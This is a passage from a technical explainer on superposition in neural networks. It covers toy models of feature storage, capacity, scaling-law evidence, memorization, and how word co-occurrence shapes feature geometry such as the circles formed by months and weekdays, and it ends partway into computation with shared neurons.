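If the features are sparse and similar in importance, the last two solutions have the lowest loss, and the fourth is better than the third whenever r is greater than 1. The third feature only has to be slightly more important than the others to get its own dimension, because the network can now give it one without dropping another feature. In the one-dimensional case, it had to be 200 times as important at p = 0.01.

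*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* trained the same toy model with six features in three dimensions and found that a feature could remain in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. The six features fit into three dimensions as three opposite pairs. To give one feature its own dimension, the network would have to fit the other five into two dimensions, either by dropping one or by arranging them in a pentagon. Both options cause errors even when only one feature is active, while opposite pairs cause none in that case. When there was only one more feature than dimensions, two of the less important features could share a dimension, and the very important feature got its own.

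Networks whose features vary in importance follow a similar pattern. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five dimensions for 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. As they made the features sparser, superposition began among the less important features and only gradually reached the most important ones.

### Why frequency is different from importance

A feature's frequency affects the loss in two ways. Storing a rare feature removes less error because it seldom occurs, but it also seldom interferes with other features. Importance affects only how much error is removed. An unimportant feature that occurs constantly interferes with its neighbors as much as an equally frequent important one would.

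Suppose two equally important features compete for one dimension, with frequencies p₁ for the more common one and p₂ for the rarer one. Dropping the rarer feature adds an error of p₂/3 − p₂²/4, and sharing the dimension adds p₁p₂/3. Halving p₂ roughly halves both errors, so the comparison hardly changes. Sharing is better when p₁ < 1 − ¾p₂, so a very rare feature is worth storing opposite any partner that isn't active nearly all the time.

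Rare features can still go unrepresented when a layer is more crowded. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, and changed the frequency of one of them. The other four moved away from that feature as it became more common and toward it as it became rarer. Once it was rare enough, its vector shrank to zero and the other four formed two opposite pairs.

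The collapse happens because a pentagon adds error even when the rare feature is absent. The other four features could form two opposite pairs, which don't interfere on inputs with a single active feature. In the pentagon, each of them adds about 0.19 to the squared error when it is active alone at full strength, as calculated earlier. If four features have frequency p and the fifth has frequency q, then on inputs with one active feature the pentagon's error is proportional to 0.19(4p + q), and the error of two pairs without the fifth feature is proportional to q. A regular pentagon with zero biases has the lower error only when q is above 0.94p. Trained networks can represent a rarer fifth feature than this, because they can stretch the pentagon and use negative biases to remove some of the interference.

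Guo and colleagues found the same tendencies in much larger toy networks. In one set of runs, they used 10,000 features with an average of ten active at once, and the most common feature occurred about six times as often as the rarest. Narrow networks were more likely to store common features than rare ones. In wider networks that stored everything, the common features occupied more of the space and received less interference. When the frequencies were more unequal, a network had to be wider to store every feature, because the rarest were stored last, but the loss was lower overall. Unlike the features in text, the features in these networks were independent and only moderately unequal in frequency.

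### Capacity as a budget

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* replaces these case-by-case comparisons with a general rule. The paper calls feature dimensionality "capacity". The features' capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so training divides a limited total among the features.

When capacity is divided among features in the best way, moving a small amount from one feature to another can't lower the loss. Extra capacity must therefore reduce the loss at the same rate, λ, for all features that share dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if even its last bit of capacity reduces the loss at a rate of at least λ, and it gets no capacity if even the first bit reduces the loss at a rate below λ. This holds for any network in which extra capacity never raises the loss and every division of the total capacity is possible.

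Whether features share a dimension depends on how the benefit changes as a feature gets more capacity. With diminishing returns, the first half of a dimension helps more than the second half, so splitting the dimension between two similar features makes sense. With increasing returns, giving the whole dimension to one of them is better.

To work this out exactly, the paper uses a network that has to compute something as well as store its inputs. The correct output is a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is the total plus a constant. A neuron that handles two features at once computes (x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂, and the last term is interference, because the correct output contains no such product. For independent features with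 mean zero and variance one, the expected loss is

L = (k − 1) Σᵢ(‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

These are again feature benefit and interference, but now a single number, k, sets the balance between them. It is the kurtosis of the inputs, the average of x⁴. Kurtosis is high when most of the variance comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

If k is 3 or less, returns never diminish, and the network simply gives full dimensions to the most important features and ignores the rest. If k is greater than 3, the outcome depends on importance:

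| Importance | Outcome |
|---|---|
| vᵢ at most 2λ/(k − 1) | Ignored |
| Between the two limits | Shared |
| vᵢ at least λ | Dedicated |

The shared range widens as k grows, and sparsity raises k. For a feature that is active with probability p and uniformly distributed around zero when active, k = 1.8/p. Sharing becomes possible when p falls below 0.6, which is close to the 0.57 we found for two equally important features in the ReLU model. At p = 0.05, k is 36, and the ratio of the shared range's upper limit to its lower limit is 17.5. At p = 0.01, the ratio is about 90.

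For example, a network might have three neurons and six features, all active 5% of the time, with five of the features having importance 1. According to the formulas, the network ignores the sixth feature if its importance is below 0.09 and gives it a full dimension if its importance is above 2.3. An importance of 2.5 is enough for a full dimension however sparse the features become. In the ReLU model, by contrast, a far more important feature could still share a dimension in an opposite pair. Features that share dimensions in the quadratic model form a single large group, so each can get any fraction of a dimension between 0 and 1, whereas a feature in an opposite pair gets about half.

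The budget argument is therefore more general than any particular threshold. The kurtosis limit of 3 is specific to this model, and training might not reach the best division of the budget.

### Weak and strong superposition

These toy results don't show whether a real language model drops most of its rare features or stores nearly all of them with some overlap. Liu and colleagues call the first case weak superposition and the second strong superposition, and argue that language models are in strong superposition. They base this on scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as the model gets larger.

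In their toy networks, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, so frequencies fall off faster when α is larger. They controlled the degree of superposition with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. With enough weight decay, the networks stored about as many features as they had dimensions, mostly the common ones, and the other vectors shrank to nearly zero. When the researchers reversed the effect and pushed every feature's vector toward length one, the networks stored all the features. This worked across a wide range of frequency distributions. Whether a feature is ignored or shares dimensions with others therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

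Loss scales differently with width in the two regimes. In weak superposition, nearly all of the loss comes from features the network dropped, so it is proportional to their total frequency. If α is greater than 1 and a network of width m stores exactly the m most common features, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). With α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only about 13%. In strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. Mean squared overlap falls as 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. The exact frequencies make little difference unless α exceeds about 1.5, when the loss falls faster. At the same width, networks with stronger superposition had a lower loss.

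In strong superposition, some features overlap more than others. The most common features, roughly m²/2 of them for a model of width m, had overlaps close to the smallest possible. The rest overlapped more, and some of the rarest were packed close together. For a width of 4,096, m²/2 is about 8 million, far more than the number of tokens in a typical vocabulary. The researchers suggest that this may be one reason language models end up in strong superposition, but they did not study the reasons directly.

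### The evidence from open models

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Besides measuring the overlaps in the output matrices, they made three further observations:

- Every token in the vocabulary had a vector of nonzero length, so the models had not dropped any.
- Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, within the range where the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/m.
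- After subtracting a constant for each model family and test dataset, the loss fell as 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, a set of models that Google DeepMind trained to study scaling, implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

The nonzero vectors are fairly weak evidence that a model stores every token well. A language model has to assign a low probability to tokens that don't fit, and it can't do this for a token whose vector has length zero. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest that this part of the training loss may keep the vectors of unimportant tokens from shrinking to zero.

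The exponent close to 1 is more informative, because weak superposition would predict a much slower decline at these token frequencies. But wider models are usually deeper too, so part of the improvement could come from the extra layers. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, try to separate the two with the formula

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

where τ is training time adjusted for the learning rate, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove. They attribute the second term to superposition and the third to layers averaging out one another's errors. The formula fits both Pythia and Chinchilla models well, although Liu and Gore consider the Pythia evidence for the width and depth terms less conclusive because those models cover a limited range of sizes.

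Liu and Gore contrast this with what they call the mainstream view, in which larger models improve because they learn rarer features or skills. On that view, the exponents depend on how frequencies fall off in the data, as they do in weak superposition. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) draws a similar distinction for training time and finds that, without superposition, learning speed depends on the statistics of the data.

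A loss proportional to 1/m could have another cause. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier theory in which many parameters perform the same task with independent errors, and a wider model averages over more of these errors. They think this theory applies mainly to models with more parameters than their task requires. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that the fits support a connection between superposition and scaling, but that the mechanism has not yet been established.

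Guo and colleagues add that the regime depends on the network's width, m. In their toy networks, the loss depended only weakly on width while the network was too narrow to store every feature, and fell as 1/m once it was wide enough. If language models work the same way, a loss proportional to 1/m suggests that they are wide enough to store most of the useful features. They also cite an experiment by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. Below a certain width, the models' loss stopped improving at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attributed to dropped features.

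The output vectors of tokens usually seem to share dimensions, and common tokens probably get more space than rare ones. This may not be true of concepts inside a model, because their frequencies could be much more uneven than those of tokens, and the toy model's predictions change when frequencies fall off very quickly.

### When training data are limited

The toy networks above were trained on new random inputs at every step. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on fixed datasets of different sizes. The data had 10,000 features, each active 0.1% of the time, and the networks in the main experiment had two hidden dimensions.

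On small datasets, the feature directions looked disordered, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon. The network had memorized the examples and stored them in superposition, much as it would otherwise store features. This works because each example has only about ten active features out of 10,000, so two examples rarely share any. On large datasets, the network stored five of the features as a pentagon and mostly ignored the others. At intermediate sizes, the error on new examples rose before it fell again, a pattern known as double descent.

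Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, replicated the main results and looked for what triggers the switch. Networks began to store features once each one appeared about ten times in the dataset, regardless of how sparse the features were, although the pattern was less clear with more hidden dimensions. However, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), by Jermyn and two of the original researchers, later reported that training had often failed to find the best solution for datasets of intermediate size. With better-chosen learning rates, memorizing gave the lowest training loss for datasets of up to about 500,000 examples, where each feature occurred about 500 times. As the datasets grew toward that size, the networks increasingly memorized clusters of similar examples instead of single ones.

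A network can also store a single example alongside features if that example is repeated in the training data. In another of Jermyn's experiments, a dataset of 30,000 examples was large enough for the network to learn five features. When one example appeared five times, the network learned only four features and stored the repeated example in place of the fifth.

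## How co-occurrence decides which concepts share directions

Most of the toy networks so far had independent features, so the presence of one feature gave no information about the others. Features in text are often correlated. "Christmas" makes "December" more likely, and a passage in Korean is almost never an HTTP request. A network can use both kinds of correlation to determine which features overlap.

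### A ranking from toy networks

Elhage and colleagues tested this in 2022 with two kinds of feature sets. In a correlated set, one random draw decides whether all the features are present or all are absent, much as fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together in pictures of animals. Each feature still takes its own random value. In an anticorrelated set, only one feature can be active at a time. The arrangement of correlated features depended on how much room the network had:

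1. With enough room, their directions were at right angles, so they did not interfere.
2. With less room, they lay side by side, with a positive overlap.
3. With very little room, they merged into a single direction.

Anticorrelated features tended to share dimensions, especially by pointing in opposite directions.

A small calculation shows why it matters which features share a direction. Suppose a network has two dimensions for two correlated sets of two features each, and each set is present with probability p. The four features fit as two opposite pairs, and each feature can be paired with the other member of its own set or with a feature from the other set. The errors below use the same assumptions as the earlier two-feature examples, with equal importance and values between 0 and 1.

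| Opposite each feature lies | Expected squared error | At p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Its companion from the same set | 2p/3 | 0.033 |
| A feature from the other set, if the sets are independent | 2p²/3 | 0.0017 |
| A feature from the other set, if the sets never occur together | 0 | 0 |

If two features from the same set share a dimension, they partly cancel each other every time that set appears. Pairing features from different sets instead limits interference to the times when both sets appear, and it also leaves the two features within each set at right angles.

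Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern when they represented two correlated sets of three features in three dimensions. Training often produced an octahedron in which each feature lay opposite one from the other set, so the three features within each set were perpendicular to one another. In a larger network with two correlated sets, the features within each set were again nearly perpendicular, although the network as a whole was in superposition. If language models do this too, a researcher who looks only at text on one topic may find little superposition.

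In an experiment on merging, networks had to represent three correlated pairs of features in two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, the six directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became less sparse, each pair gradually collapsed into its principal component, the direction (a + b)/√2 along which the two features a and b vary most.

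Merging two features makes sense when the network has only one dimension for them. Storing one feature and dropping the other gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. If the network instead merges them and outputs the average of the two values for both, the error is only p/12, about a quarter as large when p is small. But the layer then holds only the sum of the two values, so even a sparse autoencoder cannot separate them.

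### When interference helps

In the examples above, interference makes the network less accurate, so training tends to reduce it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (March 2026) argues that interference between correlated features can also help the network reconstruct them.

Suppose the words "Hong" and "Kong" always appear together in a text, and a network has one dimension for both. It can store both words in the same direction, each with a weight of 0.71. When both are present, the readout for "Hong" is 0.5 of signal from "Hong" plus 0.5 of interference from "Kong", which adds up to the correct value of 1. If the network stored the words in opposite directions, they would cancel.

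Principal component analysis (PCA) extends this to many words. It finds the directions along which a dataset varies most, and the best linear autoencoder with m dimensions keeps the top m of them. Suppose the data vary along only m directions, which makes them "low rank". The linear autoencoder then rebuilds every feature exactly. Leaving aside a constant, the readout of feature i is

‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + interference = fᵢ

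where fᵢ is the feature's value, so

interference = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ

The feature's own vector is too short to supply the full value, and the interference supplies exactly the missing part. This is consistent with the earlier result that linear networks do best by leaving features out, because that result assumed independent features, which make the data vary in as many directions as there are features.

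Real text is only approximately low rank. A few directions account for much of the variation in which words appear, and the remaining variation adds errors to each readout. Some of these errors are false signals for absent words, which a ReLU with a negative bias can remove. A network can therefore both use helpful interference and filter out harmful interference, even for a single word.

To filter interference with a ReLU, the network needs a vector of about length one for each of its d features, so its squared weights add up to about d. The squared weights of a projection onto m principal components add up to only m. In the Hong Kong example, the projection's total is 1 instead of 2. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, it is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

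Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, so it favors the projection. A tight bottleneck, with far fewer dimensions than features, also favors it because the gap between m and d is larger. This fits the earlier result that ReLU networks switched from a circle to opposite pairs as they got wider. The data had 12 features with calendar-like correlations, and the networks switched at six dimensions, just enough for six pairs.

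### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

To test the idea on real correlations, the researchers used a bag of words, which records the words that appear in a text and ignores their order. From WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing common function words such as prepositions. They combined every 20 consecutive records (lines or paragraphs) into one sample. Each sample is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, with a one for each word that appears in those records. There were about 1.6 million training samples and 180,000 validation samples.

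The network was the ReLU toy model from the earlier sections. Each word was a feature, so the researchers knew every feature and how often any two occurred together.

Other words in the input helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". When "Christmas" was the only word, the network's output for it was about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas", other words, such as "December" or "Day", brought the output closer to 1. When "December" appeared without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU kept the output for "Christmas" near zero. The same bias makes that output too low when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context. If all twelve months appeared, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly canceled, because the months' directions were spread around a circle.

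The network relied on context even more for rarer words. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, it recovered more than half of the variance in real samples but almost none when each word appeared alone. The network doesn't store much about the word "Beatles" itself, and its output for that word depends largely on whether the text is about the Beatles.

Words on similar subjects had similar directions. With 200 dimensions for 10,000 words, verbs, proper names and sports words formed clusters. Science words also formed a cluster, with separate regions for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them, as expected from the weight argument. Even poorly reconstructed words, with less than 30% of their variance recovered, fell into sensible clusters. A concept can therefore have a meaningful position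 among its neighbors even when the layer stores little about that concept in particular.

The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and PCA on the raw word counts gives the same circle. A linear decoder without a ReLU recovered 98% of the months' variance, so their directions did not need to be at right angles for it to work. The paper calls this linear superposition. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition by a looser standard, which required recovering only half of the variance, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear readout.

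As the researchers widened the network, the months moved toward right angles, while the Roman numerals, which are rarer, still had an ordered structure. This fits the 2022 ranking, in which correlated features become perpendicular if there is room. It also shows that common features get that room first. The results differ more when there isn't enough room. In the earlier experiment, each feature was correlated with only one other, so compression made the two identical. A word in real text co-occurs with many others in different proportions, so its direction can be close to theirs and still be distinct.

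The researchers found similar clusters and a circle of weekdays with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They also found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer they had trained to list the words that had appeared so far. That task is nearly the same as rebuilding a bag of words, so the result is weak evidence about models that predict the next token.

### Circles in language models

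Full-sized language models have such circles as well. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for them in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped sparse autoencoder latents whose decoder vectors pointed in similar directions, then rebuilt the models' activations from one group at a time. In both models, the days of the week formed a circle in one group's reconstruction, and the months formed a circle in another's. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century also formed a circle, in order.

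Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the circles with the same kind of statistics as the bag-of-words experiments. They start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn only from how often words occur near each other. The dot product of two word vectors in these models approximates

log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

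where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. The value is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that occur together more often than by chance.

For two months, this value depends almost entirely on the time between them. January and February have about the same value as November and December. If we put the values for all twelve months in a table, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The principal components of any such table are waves, which come in pairs of a sine and a cosine. The slowest pair completes one cycle per year and has the largest amplitude, so the two main coordinates of month t are proportional to

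cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12)

These are the coordinates of a circle. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with time, as it roughly does in Wikipedia, the amplitude of the wave with n cycles per year is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off. The faster waves are weaker and show up as ripples on the circle. For historical years, which don't repeat, the same theory predicts an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found that both predictions matched word embeddings and the internal activations of large language models.

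They then removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics, and the embeddings still placed the months in order around a circle. (They left out May because it is also an ordinary verb.) The order survives because the months' co-occurrences with other words also reflect the seasons. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

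A word's direction therefore depends on all the words it occurs with, and two words can have similar directions without appearing together. "Color" and "colour" rarely occur in the same article, but we expect their vectors to be close because they occur with the same words. This complicates the rule, drawn from toy experiments, that features which never co-occur point in opposite directions, because the anticorrelated features in those experiments had nothing else in common.

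*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory from calendars to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, for example, the co-occurrence of two chords stays roughly the same when both are transposed or inverted. This symmetry accounts for 82% of the co-occurrence structure and predicts the shape the chord embeddings form. The paper derives its results for word embeddings and suggests that the activations of language models may follow the same rule.

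### What happens to one direction per concept

A circle takes up a plane, so it isn't obvious whether we should count seven features for the seven days or one feature with two dimensions. Engels and colleagues define a multi-dimensional feature as a function that assigns several numbers to an input. To count as a real one, it must not be reducible to simpler features. They call it reducible in two cases:

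- Its parts are independent. Latitude and longitude could be an example, since a place's latitude reveals little about its longitude.
- Its parts are never active together. Dog breeds could be an example, if each breed has its own direction.

The circle of days passes both tests under any rotation of the axes. Its two coordinates are not independent, because their squares always sum to 1, and most days have a nonzero value on both.

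Engels and colleagues therefore revise the superposition hypothesis. In their version, the activation vector is a sum

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers and the matrix Vᵢ places it in a small subspace of the layer. Different subspaces are nearly at right angles, but directions within one subspace can overlap freely. They still consider these features linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

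When the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, neighboring days are 51 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.62. Each day still has its own direction, which a readout with a high enough threshold can identify, but the days no longer behave like separate features. The sum of the vectors for Monday and Wednesday points exactly toward Tuesday, and increasing "Monday" in the model's activations also changes the readouts for several other days.

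The bag-of-words results suggest that the activations could also be described as seven ordinary features in linear superposition. Both descriptions fit, so the shape alone isn't enough to choose between them.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* proposes distinguishing presence-coding features, which record whether something is there, such as the word "cat", from value-coding features, which record a quantity, such as an angle or a latitude. If presence-coding features form a circle, correlations in the data should explain it, but value-coding features can form one without those correlations because the model needs the values for a calculation.

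The researchers trained two small networks on data without correlations. One added whole numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. The other received two of the thousand largest US cities and predicted which of eight compass directions one lay in from the other. The number embeddings contained circles, and a linear readout recovered the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted to, with an R² of 0.98. The researchers then removed different parts of the embeddings to check whether the networks used the circles and coordinates.

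| Embeddings | Accuracy on compass directions | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98% | 100% |
| Only the dimensions that hold the values | 93% | 94% |
| Everything except those dimensions | 22% | 3% |

Value-coding features are harder to reconcile with the linear representation hypothesis than circles are. Doubling a presence-coding feature can mean the concept is more strongly present, but doubling a feature that codes for the cosine of an angle gives the cosine of a different angle, or a number that isn't a cosine.

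Months and weekdays in a language model may belong to both types. Karkada and colleagues show that their co-occurrence is enough to produce the circles. But Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that both models calculate with them when asked, for example, which day comes a certain number of days after another. These interventions don't show why the circles formed, because a circle could arise from the statistics of text and later become useful for arithmetic.

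### The same arrangement in different training runs

If co-occurrence decides the arrangement, networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights should arrive at similar arrangements. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using small networks that had to name the class with the most evidence in the input. They compared three kinds of data. In the first, all inputs were independent. In the second, each class had a partner that was active at the same time. In the third, the classes followed a cycle like the months, so each class often occurred with its neighbors.

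They trained ten networks for each condition and listed the cosines between all pairs of class directions in each network. They then correlated these lists for all 45 pairs of networks. A correlation of 1 would mean two networks had the same pattern of overlap between classes.

| Correlations in the data | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
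| None | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Partners | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Cycle | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

When inputs were independent, the random initialization mostly determined which ones became neighbors. Partners ended up at right angles, as in the 2022 experiments, but the rest of the arrangement could vary. The cycle fixed nearly everything about the arrangement except its overall orientation.

The agreement also affected how the networks failed. The researchers searched for small changes to an input that exploit interference to make a network choose the wrong class. Changes designed for one network also worked on another 98% of the time with cyclic data, compared with only 5% with independent data.

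In image classifiers trained on four standard datasets, the class directions in the last layer agreed across training runs with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99, and similar classes such as cats and dogs lay close together. This is good evidence that real data constrain how the directions are arranged. However, it covers only the final layer and at most 200 labeled classes, while a language model's intermediate layers have far more features and no labels.

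Elhage and colleagues asked whether correlations between concepts determine which ones share a neuron, because the answer affects how researchers can detect polysemantic neurons. If the groupings were random, a researcher could detect these neurons by training a second model and checking whether the same concepts shared a neuron again. To the extent that correlations determine the groupings, the second model would repeat them and the test would miss these neurons.

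### Measuring which features interfere

Researchers usually measure interference by the cosine between two directions. Two papers from 2026 argue that this measure is incomplete and propose different additions to it.

Ivanov and colleagues look for groups of features. Their example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The two separate groups are hard to see in a list of the five directions, especially if someone rotates the space or shuffles the list.

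They combine all the feature vectors into one matrix, F = WWᵀ, which doesn't depend on the order of the features. F multiplies every vector in an eigenspace by the same factor, the eigenvalue. In the example, the eigenvalue is 3/2 for the plane and 2 for the axis. A feature's spectral measure gives the fraction of its squared length in each eigenspace. A feature is spectrally localized if it lies entirely in one eigenspace. "Rock" lies entirely in the plane and "heads" entirely on the axis, so the measure recovers the two groups. The dimensionality of a localized feature is its squared length divided by the eigenvalue, which is 2/3 for "rock" and 1/2 for "heads".

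The measure can group features that don't interfere. If we added a second coin on a fourth axis, F would stretch both coin axes by 2, and the measure would put all four sides in one eigenspace even though the coins don't interfere. It also can't explain why features share a subspace. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish structural interference, which reflects a real relationship between concepts, from incidental interference, which only saves space. The measure doesn't distinguish the two, because three unrelated sparse features can form the same triangle as rock, paper and scissors. It applies to any weight matrix, but the theory of localization behind it requires features to fill the available dimensions, which its authors have confirmed only in toy models.

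Information about co-occurrence can help here. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define effective interference as

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

Here ρᵢⱼ is the cosine between two directions, πᵢⱼ is how often both are active on the same input, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their values on those inputs. Suppose Mᵢⱼ is 1. Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 that are active together on 0.1% of inputs have an effective interference of 0.0005. Two with a cosine of 0.1 that are active together on 10% of inputs have an effective interference of 0.01, twenty times as much. If two directions are never active together, their effective interference is zero however much they overlap.

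Costa and Tolooshams applied the measure to sparse autoencoders with 16,384 latents, trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. In the most restricted version, where the encoder and decoder shared the same vectors, overlap across the whole dictionary grew during training, but effective interference fell after an early peak. Training had moved latents that were often active together toward right angles with each other and let the others overlap.

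In standard sparse autoencoders, which have separate encoder and decoder vectors, many latents that were often active together kept a positive overlap. In absolute value, the interactions between latents added up to 40–50% of the squared length of the reconstructed activations. After positive and negative interactions canceled, 15–25% remained.

These numbers describe the latents, and a model's own features may interact differently. Measuring those interactions would require knowing the model's true features and how often they are active together. The researchers also warn that a positive sign means only that two contributions reinforce each other, not that the reconstruction is better or that the latents are easier to interpret.

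### Which neighbors to expect and when sharing is harmless

In a wide layer, a common concept's direction is probably nearly perpendicular to those of the concepts it often occurs with. For a rarer concept, or in a more crowded layer, the closest directions should belong to concepts from the same contexts, so a feature for one chemical element would lie near those for others. Concepts whose directions overlap negatively are more likely to come from unrelated contexts. In language models, the best evidence for these predictions comes from words for times and places, which co-occur in unusually regular patterns.

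One polysemantic neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. These contexts rarely coincide, but this is weak evidence that co-occurrence decides which concepts share a neuron, because most pairs of rare concepts seldom coincide and a random grouping would usually look much the same. A stronger test would check whether the concepts in a neuron occur together less often than randomly chosen concepts of the same frequency. Researchers would also have to decide how much text counts as "together". "January" and "February" never occupy the same token, but they often appear on the same page, and the circle of months in the Wikipedia experiment depends on samples of 20 records.

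Sharing a direction is therefore nearly harmless for concepts that almost never occur together, and it can help those that usually do. Errors come from unusual combinations, such as a text that mentions Christmas but nothing else connected with it, or one that has all the words that usually appear with "Beatles" but is about another band.

Interventions can create such combinations on purpose. If a researcher adds one concept's direction to the model's activations on a text where that concept would never occur, overlaps that normally have no effect can change the readouts of other concepts. Two concepts may therefore share a direction without harming the model's predictions and still be difficult to change separately.

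## Why some concepts line up with single neurons

The toy networks in the last three sections compressed their features into a layer without neurons. In such a layer, a feature could have its own dimension without lining up with any axis. The privileged basis of an MLP layer makes features more likely to line up with single neurons, but a shortage of neurons or an accident of training can still put several features on one neuron.

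### A toy model with hidden neurons

Elhage and colleagues gave their toy model neurons by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

When neurons have a ReLU, two features can no longer share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If their weights on a neuron are 1 and −1, the second feature pushes the neuron below zero, the ReLU outputs 0, and the layer loses the feature. A feature with weights of 0.71 and −0.71 on two neurons is partly lost. When it is active alone, only the first neuron fires, so the readout is 0.5 instead of 1.

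Features therefore depend mainly on positive weights. Two directions with no negative weights can be at right angles only if they share no neurons, because every shared neuron adds a positive amount to their dot product. Five such features can fit into five neurons without interference only if each has its own neuron.

The researchers trained this model with ten features and five neurons, making each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. Because the networks were hard to train, the researchers trained 1,000 at each sparsity level and kept the one with the lowest loss. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became sparser, neurons began to represent a few features and then more, and some networks had both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons.

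Features that shared neurons still tended to occupy a definite set of them. There can be more sets than neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, for example, so ten features could each have their own pair. Each pair would share one neuron with six others, and a negative bias could remove the interference as long as only one feature was active.

This model's weakness is that the hidden ReLU doesn't help with the task. If the hidden layer has a bias, training makes the bias positive, so the neurons stay above zero and behave linearly. Even without a bias, a network with enough features can imitate one by averaging over them. Elhage and colleagues therefore turned to a task that requires the ReLU.

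### Computing with shared neurons

In the new task, features can be negative and the network has to output their absolute values. Two neurons are enough to do this exactly for one feature:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The researchers gave a network 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to compute the absolute values of 20 features using two neurons for each. When features were common, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were sparse enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons and used the same neurons to compute the absolute values, so it computed with features in superposition as well as storing them.

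At intermediate levels of sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic, while some others were highly polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for one or more others. Nearly all of these neurons' strongest activations came from the primary feature, but their weaker activations came from a mixture of features. Researchers had seen the same pattern in language models.

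The researchers also worked out how one network separated two features that share a neuron. Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), and the network adds half of this activation to the first output and twice it to the second.

| Input | Neuron | Added to output 1 | Added to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

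If all the weights had been 1 or −1, both false signals would have been 1. The unequal weights shrink one to 0.25 and raise the other to 4. A second neuron, which fires when x₁ is positive, then pushes output 2 far below zero, so the final ReLU sets it to zero. As a result, the network probably misses the second feature whenever x₁ is also positive.

### Many ANDs from few neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed how far this kind of sharing can go in principle. In the paper's main task, each of n features is on or off, and the network has to compute the logical AND of every pair. For example, the AND of "French" and "law" is on only for French-language texts about law.

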